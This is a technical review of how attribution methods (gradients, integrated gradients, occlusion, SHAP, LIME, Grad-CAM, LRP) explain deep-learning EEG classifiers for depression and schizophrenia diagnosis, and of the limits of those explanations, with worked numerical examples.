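# Post hoc explanation of deep-learning EEG classifiers in psychiatric diagnosis: what attribution and latent-projection methods can and cannot show

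## EEG classifiers in psychiatry and the questions an explanation may answer

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage differences at the scalp over time. Hospitals use it mainly for epilepsy. Researchers have also trained neural networks to distinguish people with a psychiatric diagnosis, such as major depression or schizophrenia, from healthy controls by their EEG alone, and some of these networks classify about nine in ten people correctly in the data their developers used. These networks have between a few thousand and hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell by inspecting them why a network put a particular person in the patient group.

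Researchers therefore run a separate procedure after training, called a post hoc explanation, to account for the classifier's output. Many of these procedures are attribution methods, which score each part of the input for its contribution to the output. The scores are often shown on a drawing of the head, with some electrodes in red. Other procedures produce a latent projection, which plots the network's internal activations as points in two or three dimensions. Readers may draw conclusions about both the network and the disorder from either kind of picture, but there can be good evidence for one conclusion and none for the other.

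### What the electrodes pick up

The voltages in an EEG arise mainly when many pyramidal neurons, which are large cells in the cortex, receive input at the same time. A channel is the signal from one electrode or from one pair of electrodes. Clinics usually place the electrodes by the 10–20 system, which spaces them at 10 or 20 percent of the total distance between fixed landmarks on the head. Letters mark the region (F for frontal, T temporal, C central, P parietal, O occipital), odd numbers the left side, even numbers the right, and z the midline. T4 is therefore over the right temporal lobe, just above the ear, and T6 is behind it. In a newer naming scheme, these two sites are T8 and P8.

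Researchers commonly describe the signal by its power in each frequency band, a named range of oscillation rates. In *Interpretable machine-learning for depression classification based on a three-component EEG marker*, Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2026) used 1 to 4 Hz for delta, 4 to 8 for theta, 8 to 13 for alpha, 13 to 30 for beta and 30 to 40 for gamma. Other laboratories use different boundaries. In *Resting-state EEG activity in depression*, Heitmann, Siani and colleagues (2026) reviewed one study that defined alpha as 7 to 11 Hz and another that defined it as 7.5 to 14 Hz, so "alpha power at T4" is not always the same measurement.

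An electrode also records activity from beyond the tissue beneath it, because current from an active patch of cortex spreads through brain, skull and scalp. This effect is called volume conduction. The paper on the analysis program *Ragu* explains that even a point-like source produces a field across the whole scalp, so most electrodes pick it up, and any single electrode picks up many sources, some of them remote. The signal also depends on the choice of reference, since a voltage is always a difference between two points. Neighbouring channels therefore record much the same signal. The review *Neural synchrony within the motor system* cites an estimate that volume conduction considerably raises the coherence (how consistently two signals keep step at a given frequency) between electrodes less than 10 cm apart. T4 and T6 are within that range, since they are a tenth of the head's circumference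 apart, or between 5 and 6 cm on most adults. If a map shows T4 in red, the source of the activity may lie somewhere other than beneath that electrode.

### Diagnosis by interview

A psychiatrist diagnoses depression or schizophrenia by interviewing the person, often with questionnaires, and comparing the symptoms with the criteria in the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM) or the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD). No EEG finding can confirm or rule out either disorder. According to Scientific American's *Psychiatrists plan to overhaul the mental health bible*, the committee planning the next DSM stated in January 2026 that Alzheimer's disease is the only diagnosis in the manual with an established biomarker, a biological sign that a laboratory can measure.

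Researchers have proposed many EEG markers of depression. Heitmann and colleagues gathered 52 studies of resting EEG in patients diagnosed by interview, and pooled the results where they could. Patients and controls did not differ reliably in delta, theta or alpha power, or in frontal alpha asymmetry, the left–right imbalance that researchers have discussed for decades. Only beta power was higher in patients, by about half a standard deviation (Hedges' g = 0.52, from six studies). The printed 95% interval, −0.06 to 0.98, includes zero, which would make the difference non-significant. But an interval starting at +0.06 would centre on 0.52, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.

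Even so, the beta result is a weak basis for a test. The six studies' results varied widely, and where a study reported several brain regions, the reviewers used the most significant one, which favours false positives. Beta power did not vary with the severity of depression, and similar increases occur in chronic pain and pathological fatigue. The editorial *Neurofeedback*, describing a review by Kopańska and colleagues, notes that studies report effects in both directions for nearly every proposed marker of depression. Mähler and Reichenbach (2025), who examined 66 recent studies in *Beyond the label "major depressive disorder"*, suspect that part of the inconsistency comes from differences between patients recruited under the same label.

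Schizophrenia is in no better position. In *Candidate biomarkers in psychiatric disorders*, Abi‐Dargham, Moeller and colleagues (2023) concluded that the overwhelming majority of candidates across psychiatry had not proved reliable, valid and useful enough for the clinic. The measures they single out for schizophrenia come from functional MRI and are intended to predict response to treatment. In *I'm Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry* (Nautilus, 2026), a former member of the DSM committee gives a reason to expect the difficulty to last: depression and schizophrenia each probably contain several subgroups that look alike but arise in different ways, so no single marker is likely to capture them all.

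Every EEG classifier in psychiatric diagnosis learns from labels based on clinicians' diagnoses, so it can at best reproduce those diagnoses from EEG data. If a diagnostic label covers several conditions, a map of what the network uses may also mix patterns from those conditions.

### From a recording to a verdict on a person

In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) studied 70 patients with moderate to severe depression and 70 healthy controls from a psychiatric hospital in Croatia. Each participant lay in a quiet, dim room for half an hour while 19 EEG channels recorded at 200 samples a second.

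Šarčević and Frid first cleaned the recordings by keeping only frequencies between 0.1 and 40 Hz and subtracting the average of all channels from each channel. Independent component analysis then split each recording into components with separate time courses, and a program discarded those it classified with high confidence as eye movement, muscle activity, heartbeat or mains hum. Šarčević and Frid kept the first 300 seconds and cut them into 2-second segments, with a new one starting every 1.5 seconds. This gave up to 199 segments per person, each a grid of 19 channels by 400 time points.

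The network takes one segment at a time and returns a probability of depression. To reach a verdict on a person with n segments, Šarčević and Frid averaged the probabilities,

P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n,

and assigned the person to the patient group if P came out above one half. By this rule the network classified 128 of the 140 people correctly. A person can land in the patient group although a good many of their segments, taken singly, point to the control group. An explanation of one segment is therefore not yet an explanation of the diagnosis.

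Their network, InceptionTime, is convolutional, meaning that it slides short filters along the signal and responds where the signal resembles the filter. The design is easiest to see in EEGNet, a smaller relative that Lawhern, Solon and colleagues (2018) built for brain–computer interfaces. Its first layer applies half-second filters, which training tunes to particular frequencies. The next layer forms weighted sums across the channels, with one weight per electrode. For example, one sum might add T4, leave out Cz and subtract F8. Later layers summarise the results over time and turn them into class probabilities. InceptionTime stacks six blocks, each of which applies filters of several lengths in parallel.

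An EEG foundation model is a large network that developers first pretrain on many unlabelled recordings, for instance by hiding stretches of signal and having the network fill them in. They then add a small output layer and adapt the whole network to a task such as detecting depression. *EEG-FM-Audit* (2026) reports roughly 1,600 to 9,400 parameters for EEGNet and 5.8 million to 253 million for four foundation models. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026) compared 30 foundation models with 25 conventionally trained networks on 57 tasks. The foundation models did better on most tasks, but larger ones were not consistently better than smaller ones. Foundation models still need substantial adaptation to each task, according to the *Systematic review of self-supervised foundation models for brain network representation using electroencephalography* (2026), which covers models up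 to July 2025. They are also harder to explain than EEGNet, because the route from an electrode to the output is longer and harder to follow. *EEG-Xplain* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes how these models cut the signal into patches and compute on abstract representations of them, and how some, such as LaBraM, first convert the waveform into discrete symbols.

Developers must test a network on people whose data were not used to train it. Up to 199 segments from each of 140 people make nearly 28,000 training examples, but segments from the same person are very similar, so the number of independent cases is still 140. A subject-level split puts all of a person's segments in either the training set or the test set. If developers instead shuffle segments freely, the network can score well by recognising individuals, which inflates accuracy. Šarčević and Frid split by person in five rounds, each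 time holding out a different fifth of the participants and training a new network on the rest, so they had five networks to explain. The worst misclassified 5 of its 28 test subjects and the best misclassified 1.

### Kinds of explanation

The alternative to explaining a network afterwards is to use a model with built-in interpretability, which means that people can inspect how it works from the start. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Robust AI in EEG Systems*, include rule-based models in this category, such as systems of if–then rules. A weighted sum of a few named EEG measurements would also qualify, because the weights show how each measurement affects the result.

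Knowing what a classifier's inputs mean does not by itself show how it reaches a decision. Zhang and colleagues reduced the EEG of 48 people to three interpretable quantities: the unevenness of front-to-back coherence in the beta band, the same measure in the gamma band, and the variability of beta asymmetry between electrodes F8 and F7. Their best classifier got 41 of the 48 people right, though this figure may be optimistic because they defined the three quantities from group comparisons in the same cohort. The classifier separates the groups with a curved boundary in the three-dimensional space of these measurements, so they used SHAP, a post hoc attribution method, to identify which quantity mattered most.

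Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns the prediction for one segment from one person, while a global explanation summarises the model's behaviour over many predictions. The head maps in EEG papers are mostly summaries, and the way they are averaged affects what they can show. Šarčević and Frid took the absolute value of each attribution score, averaged over the 400 time points to get one number per channel, then averaged over each person's segments, and then over people and the five networks. Taking absolute values erases the difference between a channel that pushes the output toward "depressed" and one that pushes it toward "healthy". Averaging over people can produce a map that fits nobody, for example when the predictions for half the patients depend on T4 and those for the other half depend on O2. Šarčević and Frid also looked for patterns at particular moments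 within segments, but found them unstable across people and networks, and concentrated on the averages.

### Four questions about one electrode

Suppose a map of this kind shows T4 in red for patients with depression. Šarčević and Frid reported a similar result: one of their five methods gave high scores at T4 in both patients and controls, and T6 came first in their combined ranking across all methods.

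The question of faithfulness is whether the model's output depends on T4, and it concerns only the network. One way to test this is to alter the T4 signal, leave the other 18 channels unchanged, and see whether the probability of depression changes. The map does not guarantee that it will, because an attribution method's scores depend on assumptions, for example about which baseline signal represents the absence of information.

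Even if the output does change, the network's dependence on T4 may be an accident of its training. A network retrained from different random starting values, or on a different set of participants, might reach the same accuracy with little use of T4, because volume conduction puts much of the same signal into T6 and F8. The first network's dependence on T4 would still be real. The question of stability is whether the map stays much the same after such retraining.

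Even if every retrained network relies on T4, activity at T4 may not differ between patients and controls. A network can also use T4 to cancel noise. If jaw-muscle activity contaminates both T4 and F8, and only F8 contains a trace of the diagnosis, subtracting T4 from F8 makes F8 more informative. T4 is then a suppressor variable, which is important to the prediction but contains no information about depression. To learn whether T4 activity differs between the groups, researchers have to compare the recordings themselves, which doesn't require a network. High attribution at T4 in both groups does not answer the question, because attribution measures the network's use of a channel, not the voltage there.

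Authors often fill this gap by appealing to plausibility, meaning that a map agrees with what experts already believe about the disorder. Šarčević and Frid note that their maps are broadly consistent with earlier findings, and they rightly decline to interpret the maps as biomarkers. When earlier findings include effects in both directions for nearly every marker, a map can easily agree with some of them.

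Finally, there is the question of whether a clinician could act on a difference at T4, if it is real. The beta-power difference of 0.52 standard deviations gives a sense of scale. If beta power follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen patient has a higher value than a randomly chosen control only 64 percent of the time. Under the same assumptions, the best single cut-off sorts about 60 percent of people correctly when the groups are of equal size. The 64 percent is the area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure of discrimination for which 50 percent is chance. Abi‐Dargham and colleagues cite an American Psychiatric Association work group that put the minimum for usefulness at 80 percent.

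A network that combines many channels can meet that standard, as Šarčević and Frid's did in its own data set, with an AUC of 98 percent. Abi‐Dargham and colleagues also ask for proof that a marker reflects the illness rather than a confounder such as medication, confirmation in an independent sample, and added value over the tools clinicians already have. They note that a diagnostic marker is less useful when it is unlikely to override a judgement based on the patient's complaints and presentation. A psychiatrist who has interviewed the patient already has that judgement, and an attribution map that shows electrode T4 in red does not indicate which treatment to choose.

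## Attribution by gradients, signal removal and Shapley values

Let x be one EEG segment, such as the 19 × 400 = 7,600 voltages in each input to Šarčević and Frid's network, and let f(x) be the probability of depression that the network outputs. Some attribution methods measure how f(x) changes when the voltages change very slightly. Others remove parts of the signal, one at a time or in many combinations. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions.

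### Gradients

A gradient map, also called a saliency map, gives each voltage xᵢ the score

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ,

the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes very slightly and all other voltages stay the same. One pass forward through the network and one pass back produce all 7,600 scores, so this is about the cheapest explanation available.

Gradients can fail to show an input's influence where the output is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although reducing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A similar problem occurs at probabilities close to 1. If the network's last step is the usual logistic function, that step shrinks the gradient 250 times more at a probability of 99.9 percent than at 50 percent,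 so the segments the network classifies most confidently can get the faintest maps. Pérez-Rosero, Lopez-Boscan and colleagues (2026), in *STF-KernelSHAP*, reduced this effect in their fidelity tests by applying gradient-based methods to the logit, the unbounded score that the network converts into a probability, but this does not remove flat regions in earlier layers.

A variant called input times gradient multiplies each gradient by the voltage:

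φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ.

For a network that computes a weighted sum of voltages, this score is weight times voltage, which is exactly what that voltage adds to the output. For other networks, the score only roughly estimates the contribution, and it is still 0 where small changes in the voltage don't change the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which collect gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the segment x:

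φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

With a flat signal as the baseline, the inputs along this line are copies of the same EEG, with amplitude scaled from zero at α = 0 to full size at α = 1. Software approximates the integral with a sum. Šarčević and Frid used 100 steps, so each segment required 100 gradient calculations. Sundararajan and colleagues give a range of 20 to 300 steps.

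The scores have a property called completeness:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′),

where d is the number of inputs. Each small step along the line changes the output by the sum of all gradients times the corresponding changes in voltage, and together the steps cover the whole difference. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. If the scores at T4 sum to 0.2, T4 accounts for 20 percentage points of the difference between this segment and the baseline. A plain gradient has no such interpretation.

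### Removing parts of the signal

Occlusion replaces a region R of the segment and measures how far the output falls:

φ_R = f(x) − f(x with R replaced).

Signal removal requires no access to the network's internals. Šarčević and Frid set a quarter of a second of one channel to zero, then moved the window along by an eighth of a second and repeated the measurement. This gave 15 positions on each of 19 channels, or 285 altered inputs per segment.

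Permutation importance replaces a channel's values with values from other segments to measure how much the network depends on the channel's original values in a given segment. Researchers often report the resulting loss of accuracy over a whole data set, but Šarčević and Frid recorded the absolute change in probability, one channel at a time.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) imitates the network near one segment with a weighted sum. The procedure switches parts of the segment on and off at random, runs the network on each altered version x_z, and chooses the coefficients β that minimise

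Σ w(z) × [f(x_z) − (β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_d z_d)]²,

where zⱼ is 1 if part j is present and 0 if it is absent. The coefficients are the scores. Zhou and colleagues give the weight w as exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the altered segment and the original. A small σ makes the fit depend almost entirely on versions close to the original. Pérez-Rosero and colleagues used 1,000 altered versions per segment.

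Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are parts of the signal. Let v(S) be the output when only the parts in the set S are present. The score of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

summed over all sets S that do not contain i. An equivalent procedure is easier to picture: start with nothing, add the parts in random order, note how much the output changes when part i arrives, and average over all possible orders. The scores again sum to the difference between the full segment and the empty one. They also treat interchangeable parts equally and give 0 to a part that never changes the output.

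Exact Shapley values require 2^d runs of the network. For 19 whole channels that is 524,288 runs per segment, and for the 4,000 segments to which Šarčević and Frid applied some of their methods it would be about 2.1 billion. Researchers therefore use approximations under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). KernelSHAP fits a weighted sum to randomly altered inputs, as LIME does, but weights a version with k of the d parts present by

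(d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)],

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts from d. With these weights, a fit to all 2^d versions gives the exact Shapley values. GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over many baselines taken from real recordings. DeepSHAP uses the backward rules of another method, DeepLIFT, and takes a set of recordings as its reference.

### Two electrodes, one source

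Suppose two neighbouring electrodes pick up the same source, and the network's output is

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂).

A signal at either electrode alone brings the output to its maximum. The output is 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for the baseline (0, 0).

The gradient is 0 for both electrodes, because the sum is 2 and the output is flat above 1. Occlusion also gives 0 for both, because removing x₁ leaves the output at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and the same holds for x₂. Integrated gradients average the gradient over the inputs (α, α) as α rises from 0 to 1, where the output is min(1, 2α). The gradient for each electrode is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so each scores 0.5. Shapley values average each electrode's contribution over the two orders in which the electrodes can be added. The first one added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each electrode again scores 0.5.

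| Method | Typical cost for one 19-channel segment | Score of each electrode in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 0 |
| Input times gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | 0.5 |
| Occlusion of whole channels | 20 forward passes | 0 |
| Permutation of whole channels | 20 forward passes | 0, unless the swapped-in value is negative |
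| LIME | about 1,000 forward passes | between 0 and 0.5, depending on σ |
| Exact Shapley values | 524,288 forward passes | 0.5 |
| KernelSHAP | several hundred forward passes or more | 0.5 |

Volume conduction produces this kind of redundancy in real recordings, though neighbouring channels are similar, not identical. Ellis, Sattiraju and colleagues (2023), in *Novel Approach Explains Spatio-Spectral Interactions in Raw Electroencephalogram Deep Learning Classifiers*, kept only 19 of 64 electrodes because scalp channels are highly correlated. An occlusion map could show low importance for T4 and T6 even if the network depends entirely on a source that reaches both. Removing both electrodes together would reveal the dependence, since f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1. It therefore makes sense to occlude groups of neighbouring electrodes as well as single ones.

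Integrated gradients and Shapley values detect the source but divide the credit for it among the electrodes it reaches. If the source contributed 1 in total and reached four electrodes equally, each would score 0.25, and an unrelated electrode that contributed 0.4 would look like the most important site on the head. The two methods can also divide credit differently. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁, because the smaller value determines the minimum, while Shapley values give each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

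Correlated channels also complicate Shapley values, because researchers can define v(S) in two ways. By default, KernelSHAP fills in absent channels from reference data, regardless of what the remaining channels contain. The other definition averages the output over the values that the absent channels would plausibly have, given the channels that are present. Under this second definition, a channel can receive credit even if the network does not use it. If f = x₁ but x₂ always equals x₁, each channel gets half the credit because x₂ provides the same information as x₁. Sarpong and Commey describe a continuing dispute over which definition to prefer and want researchers to report which one they used. Filling in from reference data is better for finding out what the network depends on, because it gives no credit to a channel that the network ignores, but it creates unrealistic inputs.

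### What counts as a missing signal

For image classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline and recommend checking that the network's output for it is close to zero. EEG has no equally obvious choice. In a network that separates patients from controls, a neutral output would be about one half, but a flat signal may not produce it. If the network returns 0.90 for a flat line and 0.95 for a patient's segment, the integrated gradients sum to 0.05 and don't account for the other 0.90. Papers should therefore report the output at the baseline.

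A flat-line baseline also affects the scores at individual time points. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is then the voltage, so the score is 0 wherever the EEG crosses zero. A 10 Hz rhythm crosses zero 20 times a second, so a time-resolved map will flicker at that rate regardless of how the network uses those moments.

Šarčević and Frid describe a baseline of Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data. Its amplitude is realistic, but if its values are independent, the noise has equal power at all frequencies, whereas EEG power falls off at higher frequencies. Pérez-Rosero and colleagues used an average of training segments as the baseline for occlusion and integrated gradients. If the segments are not aligned to a common event, their peaks and troughs largely cancel, so such an average is probably close to a flat line.

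Using real segments from other people as the baseline avoids these problems. Šarčević and Frid used 40 randomly chosen training segments as the baseline for DeepSHAP. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that when the baseline is a set of inputs, the scores sum to f(x) minus the mean output over the set. The scores therefore depend on who is in the set. For a patient's segment, this difference may be large if the set contains healthy controls but almost zero if it contains other patients.

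These choices can change a map considerably. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assign one half to each input, but from (1, 0) they assign everything to x₂. They also cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which a zero baseline and a mean baseline gave opposite signs for most features of the same input. Šarčević and Frid, however, found that their channel rankings stayed similar under two baselines. It is unclear what the second baseline was, because their methods section describes it as noise and their results section describes it as specific to each subject.

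Removing a single channel also creates an input unlike any in the network's training data. Šarčević and Frid subtracted the all-channel average, which makes the 19 signals sum to zero at every moment, so T4 always equals minus the sum of the other 18. They later rescaled each channel, which changes the weights in this sum but not the dependence. Setting T4 alone to zero, or replacing it with T4 from another person, breaks this dependence, which held in every training segment. If the output then changes, the cause may be the impossible combination of signals rather than the loss of information at T4. Filling T4 with the value that the other channels imply would keep the input realistic but restore the signal that the researcher wanted to remove.

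### From time points to electrodes

A head map needs one number per electrode, but most methods produce a score for every time point or window. Ma and Wang add up the signed scores in each channel. If the method is complete, the channel totals sum to f(x) − f(x′). Averaging absolute values, as Šarčević and Frid did, no longer guarantees this sum and can reverse the ranking of channels. Suppose one channel has the scores +0.3, −0.3, +0.2 and −0.2 at four time points, and another has +0.1 at all four. The signed sums are 0 and 0.4, which ranks the second channel higher, while the mean absolute values are 0.25 and 0.1, which ranks the first higher.

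The better summary depends on the purpose. Absolute values show that the network responds to a channel even when positive and negative scores cancel out, but they can also make a channel look important when its scores merely fluctuate. Signed sums show a channel's net contribution towards a diagnosis, but they hide strong effects in opposite directions. Both summaries use the same underlying scores, so a study could easily report both.

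The choice of segments also affects what the attributions can show. Ma and Wang averaged only over segments that the network classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.7, and Šarčević and Frid computed integrated gradients on correctly classified segments. Their averages therefore describe correct classifications and do little to explain the network's mistakes.

### Scores for frequency bands

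A score for the voltage at one moment cannot be assigned to a frequency band, because the voltage is the sum of all rhythms. Researchers therefore remove a band and observe the effect on the classifier. Ellis and colleagues converted a channel to the frequency domain with a Fourier transform, set the coefficients of one band to zero and converted the result back to voltages. Ma and Wang used a band-stop filter, which suppresses one range of frequencies and lets the others through.

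Ma and Wang then took the filtered signal as the baseline for integrated gradients. For channel c and band b, they added up the scores at all time points of the channel:

B(c, b) = Σₜ (x_c,t − x′_c,t) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_c,t dα,

where x′ is the segment with band b filtered out of channel c. The other channels keep their recorded values, so completeness makes this sum equal to f(x) − f(x′). That is simply occlusion of one band in one channel, and two forward passes would give the same number without the integral.

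The score therefore shares the weakness of occlusion. If O1 and O2 carry the same alpha rhythm and either is enough for the network, removing alpha from one of them changes nothing, and both score 0. Removing the band from all channels at once avoids this but no longer shows which channels mattered. Removing a band can also leave part of a rhythm behind. A 10 Hz rhythm with sharp peaks has part of its energy at 20 Hz, in the beta band, which remains after a filter removes alpha.

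### Why Grad-CAM locates electrodes poorly

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) does not score the input directly. It uses the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, where Aₖ(t) is the response of filter k at time t. For a network that processes time series, the map is

M(t) = max(0, Σₖ aₖ Aₖ(t)),

where aₖ is the average over time of ∂f/∂Aₖ(t). It shows at which moments the layer's features support the chosen class, and it costs one forward pass and one partial backward pass.

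The Grad-CAM formula has an index for time but none for electrodes. InceptionTime, which Šarčević and Frid used, applies its filters to all 19 channels jointly, so by the last block each feature mixes signals from all of them. EEGNet combines the electrodes in its second layer. Stretching the map from a late layer back to the shape of the input therefore gives every electrode the same curve. Šarčević and Frid recognised this problem and supplemented Grad-CAM with input times gradient. Any difference between electrodes in the results they list under Grad-CAM must therefore come from input times gradient.

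Foundation models have a related problem. Ma and Wang point out that Grad-CAM was designed for the spatial feature maps of image networks, which have no direct equivalent in transformers that process patches of EEG. A position in a late layer may still be labelled as one patch, but it also contains information from many others.

### Scoring channel, time and frequency together

A network may depend on a rhythm only at certain electrodes and only for part of a segment. Separate maps of channels, moments and bands would miss such a combination. Ellis and colleagues warned in 2023 that a SHAP-style search over combinations could require too much computation for EEG, because every altered input must be converted to the frequency domain and back. Pérez-Rosero and colleagues made the search feasible by using larger parts of the input and testing only a small random sample of combinations.

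STF-KernelSHAP (for space, time and frequency) divides an EEG segment into cells, each covering one frequency band in one time window of one channel. It removes the frequency content of a random selection of cells, converts the rest into voltages and runs the network on the result. After 500 such combinations, it uses the KernelSHAP regression to estimate a Shapley value for every cell. The baseline is the flat signal that remains when every cell is removed.

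Pérez-Rosero and colleagues tested the method on recordings of 120 children, half of whom had a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The 19 channels, five bands and single 4-second window gave 95 cells, so 500 combinations are a reasonable basis for the estimates. For comparison, they also ran ordinary KernelSHAP, which scored 9,728 separate voltages from the same number of combinations, with settings that allowed at most 200 voltages a nonzero score. Because the ADHD analysis used only one window, it could not show which moments in a segment influenced the network's output.

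A second test, on healthy volunteers who imagined moving one hand, did use several windows. For a person whom the network classified well, the strongest scores were in the alpha band between 2.5 and 5 seconds, when the imagining took place. This is a useful check because the timing was known in advance. But 64 channels, four windows and four bands make 1,024 cells, about twice the number of combinations, and again at most 200 could receive a score. Many of the zeros in these maps may therefore be due to the settings rather than the network.

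In the ADHD maps, the patterns were clearer from delta to beta than in gamma. Pérez-Rosero and colleagues note that the recordings also have most of their power at low frequencies, and take this match as a sign that the method captures the dominant components of the signal. The flat baseline could also explain the match, because removing a strong band changes the voltages more than removing a weak one. Gamma may therefore score low because there was little of it to remove. Replacing each cell with the same cell from another child, instead of deleting it, would help distinguish the two explanations.

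## Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the network's output score among the neurons of the last layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and continues until the shares reach the input voltages. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for image classifiers. Like a gradient map, LRP takes one forward and one backward pass and needs no baseline signal. But the user has to choose a rule for dividing the shares, and two rules can give different maps for the same network and segment. DeepLIFT, a closely related method, divides the difference between the network's output for the segment and its output for a reference input.

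### Dividing the score

A neuron j multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢⱼ and adds up the results, together with a constant bⱼ called the bias. It then passes the total through an activation function, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with 0. Let zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ be the contribution of input i, and zⱼ the total. If the neuron has relevance Rⱼ, the basic rule passes

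Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

to input i. An input that feeds several neurons adds up what it receives from each of them. The procedure starts by giving the chosen output neuron a relevance equal to its score f(x), then applies the rule layer by layer.

If there are no biases, the shares that each neuron j passes to its inputs sum to its relevance Rⱼ, so the total relevance in every layer is f(x). This property, called conservation, resembles the completeness of integrated gradients, except that the scores add up to the whole output rather than its difference from a baseline. If there is a bias, it also receives a share. For example, if zⱼ is 4 and bⱼ is 1, a quarter of the neuron's relevance goes to the bias and does not reach the EEG signal.

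A relevance map can satisfy conservation without being meaningful. Bach and colleagues show this by dividing the output of a weighted sum among its inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The relevance scores add up to the output, but every input gets the same sign as the prediction, including inputs that contributed against it.

### One neuron under different rules

Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 2 from one channel and 1 from another, with weights 1 and −1 and no bias. The weighted inputs are 2 and −1, so the output is 1. If this output is the score to be explained, the basic LRP rule assigns the channels relevance scores of 2 and −1.

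The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the second input were 1.99, the total would be 0.01, and a relevance of 1 arriving at the neuron would be split into 200 and −199. The epsilon rule prevents this by enlarging the denominator:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ.

In the original example, ε = 1 makes the denominator 2, so the channels get 1 and −0.5, and half the relevance is lost. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used this value in the classification layer of a network for tissue images. The loss depends on the size of the totals, since the same ε removes only about 1 percent when zⱼ is 100. It would help if papers reported ε and the fraction of the score that reaches the input.

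Bach and colleagues also proposed a rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α × zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ + β × zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) × Rⱼ, with α + β = 1,

where zⱼ⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions and zⱼ⁻ the sum of the negative ones. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives a positive-only rule. Two later rules appear in work on EEG foundation models. The gamma rule increases each positive weight by a fraction γ of itself before dividing the relevance, and the squared-weight rule divides it in proportion to wᵢⱼ², whatever the inputs are.

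| Rule | Channel with weight 1 | Channel with weight −1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 1.67 | −0.67 | 1 |
| Positive-only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| α = β = ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Squared weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The rule determines whether the subtracted channel appears on the map and, if so, in which colour. If the network subtracts T4 from F8 to cancel muscle noise, a positive-only map leaves T4 blank. Yet raising T4's input from 1 to 2 would lower the neuron's output from 1 to 0, so a blank electrode on such a map is not evidence that the network ignores that channel.

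Raw EEG adds a complication because its voltages can be positive or negative. A voltage of −1 with a weight of −1 contributes +1. A positive-only rule in the first layer would therefore assign relevance to T4 during only one half of each cycle. In later layers of a ReLU network, activations are never negative, so the sign of a contribution depends only on the weight.

### When LRP equals input times gradient

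Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that in a network whose only activation function is ReLU, the epsilon rule with a negligible ε gives the same scores as input times gradient. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reached the same conclusion in a different way. If a study of such a network reports that the two methods agree, the agreement is not independent confirmation of either method's scores.

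The epsilon rule then has the same problem with saturation as gradients. In the earlier example, two electrodes pick up one source and f = min(1, x₁ + x₂). A ReLU network can compute this as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). At (1, 1) the hidden neuron outputs 0, so the rule assigns the entire score to the output bias of 1 and gives both electrodes 0.

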